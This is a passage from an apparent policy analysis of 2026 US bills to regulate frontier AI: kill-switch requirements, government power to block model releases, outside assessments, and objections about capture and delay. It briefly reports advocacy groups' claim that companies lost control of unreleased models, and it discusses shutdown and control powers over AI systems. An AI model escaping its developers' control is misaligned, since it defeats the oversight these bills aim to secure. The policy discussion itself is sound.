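In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also in response to the Hugging Face hack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", Law360 reported (*Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill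 Switch' On Risky Systems*).

A test result like AISI's is evidence of what a system can do, so it might fit this standard better than it fits the FRONTIER Act's. The shutdown duty would be easy to meet in version B but impossible in version C. Unless the bill makes an exception, the duty could therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

The Senate became more active in September. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Five days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The American AI Security Act also dates from September, and Congress had not passed it by 6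 December.

### Whether the government should have this power

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for giving the government the power to block a model after an outside assessment. A written assessment would give the developer something specific to answer, which Anthropic said it lacked in June. It would also make it harder for officials to act on a rumour or a grudge.

Anthropic's draft legislation made some safety advocates doubt the company. Politico published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The company said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's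 "exclusive means" clause carries some of the same risk, because any bill that replaces the government's existing powers may offer an inadequate substitute.

OpenAI proposed a weaker system in June. Its blueprint would make testing by CAISI mandatory but give the government no power to block a release (Khan, 2026, *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*). In version A, officials would then know about the danger in time but could only ask the developer to wait. A company with large government contracts and a reputation to protect probably wouldn't release a model after a failed government test, but the law has to deal with other companies too.

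More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, want the government to set binding standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), they also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

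Rasser, who criticised the haste of the June order, proposes a review agency that would have a mutual recognition arrangement with its counterparts in allied countries. Congress passed a law in 2012 that allows similar agreements for drugs, so the FDA can rely on British and European inspections of medicine factories instead of sending its own inspectors. An agreement of this kind for AI could let an American agency accept AISI's test results without repeating all the work, which would be especially useful when there are only ten days before a release.

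The United States would still need rules on which tests count and what happens when two allies disagree. If a foreign result were to decide anything by itself, Congress would also have to authorise that clearly, because of the court ruling against handing an agency's decisions to outsiders. A more modest version would have the agency accept AISI's measurements as reliable and decide for itself whether they justify an order. That seems the better design, because a British tester can measure how often a model breaks into a network but can't judge how much risk Americans should accept.

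The Cato Institute's main objections to giving an agency this kind of power are that companies may capture the agency, politicians may misuse the power, and the agency may delay useful products.

Large developers could capture the testing process because they have the staff to help write the tests and the money to pass them, which small rivals may lack. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by reserving its most expensive duties for the largest companies. It also requires outside assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they are. But the developer would still choose its assessor, and an assessor that depends on a few rich clients has reason to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government evaluators, though some of them may hope to work later for the companies they evaluate.

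The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, decide whether to block a model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, and so could block a critic's model but not a friend's. Supporters can reply that export control law already gives the government this opportunity, with less review. The bill would at least require written reasons, a notice to Congress within three days and a hearing. Those protections would make abuse easier to expose but might not prevent it in the first 45 days.

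**Delay.** The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of an application, and a frontier model can be out of date by then. Delay also creates safety risks, because the people who defend networks need good models too. This objection is strongest against the MONITOR Act, under which a slow regulator keeps every new model off the market. A deadline would help, but if a model is approved automatically when it passes, an overworked agency will let some dangerous ones through. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because a model would come out on schedule if the Secretary were slow to act.

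A temporary order with a short deadline and a real hearing seems easiest to defend against Cato's objections. Such an order depends on officials learning about a danger early, so it would work much better with the mandatory testing in the SAFE AI Act. Licensing would be justified if models became so dangerous that even a few days of public access could cause a catastrophe, or if developers planned to publish the weights of such models.

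### What changes in January 2027

Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will die when it ends on 3 January. Sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would then have to reintroduce them, while the SAFE AI Act can simply be introduced in the new Congress.

Democrats will then control both houses, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. That should help all three proposals, whose lead sponsors are mostly Democrats. Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's consent. They could demand the evaluation behind the June order, or ask why CAISI didn't respond to a particular British warning.

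Congress would have to pass a statute to create a new power to block models, and the President would have to sign it or let it become law unsigned. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Leaders could attach an AI bill to a defence or funding bill that the President wants, but he could still veto the whole package.

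Some Republicans might help pass such a bill. Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act, and Moran has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI by supporting safeguards.

If the President signed the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act on 1 March 2027, its emergency powers would be available almost immediately, but much of the bill would take effect later. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the rules for licensing outside assessors would be due by 28 August 2027. If the first assessor got its licence that day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start in September 2028.
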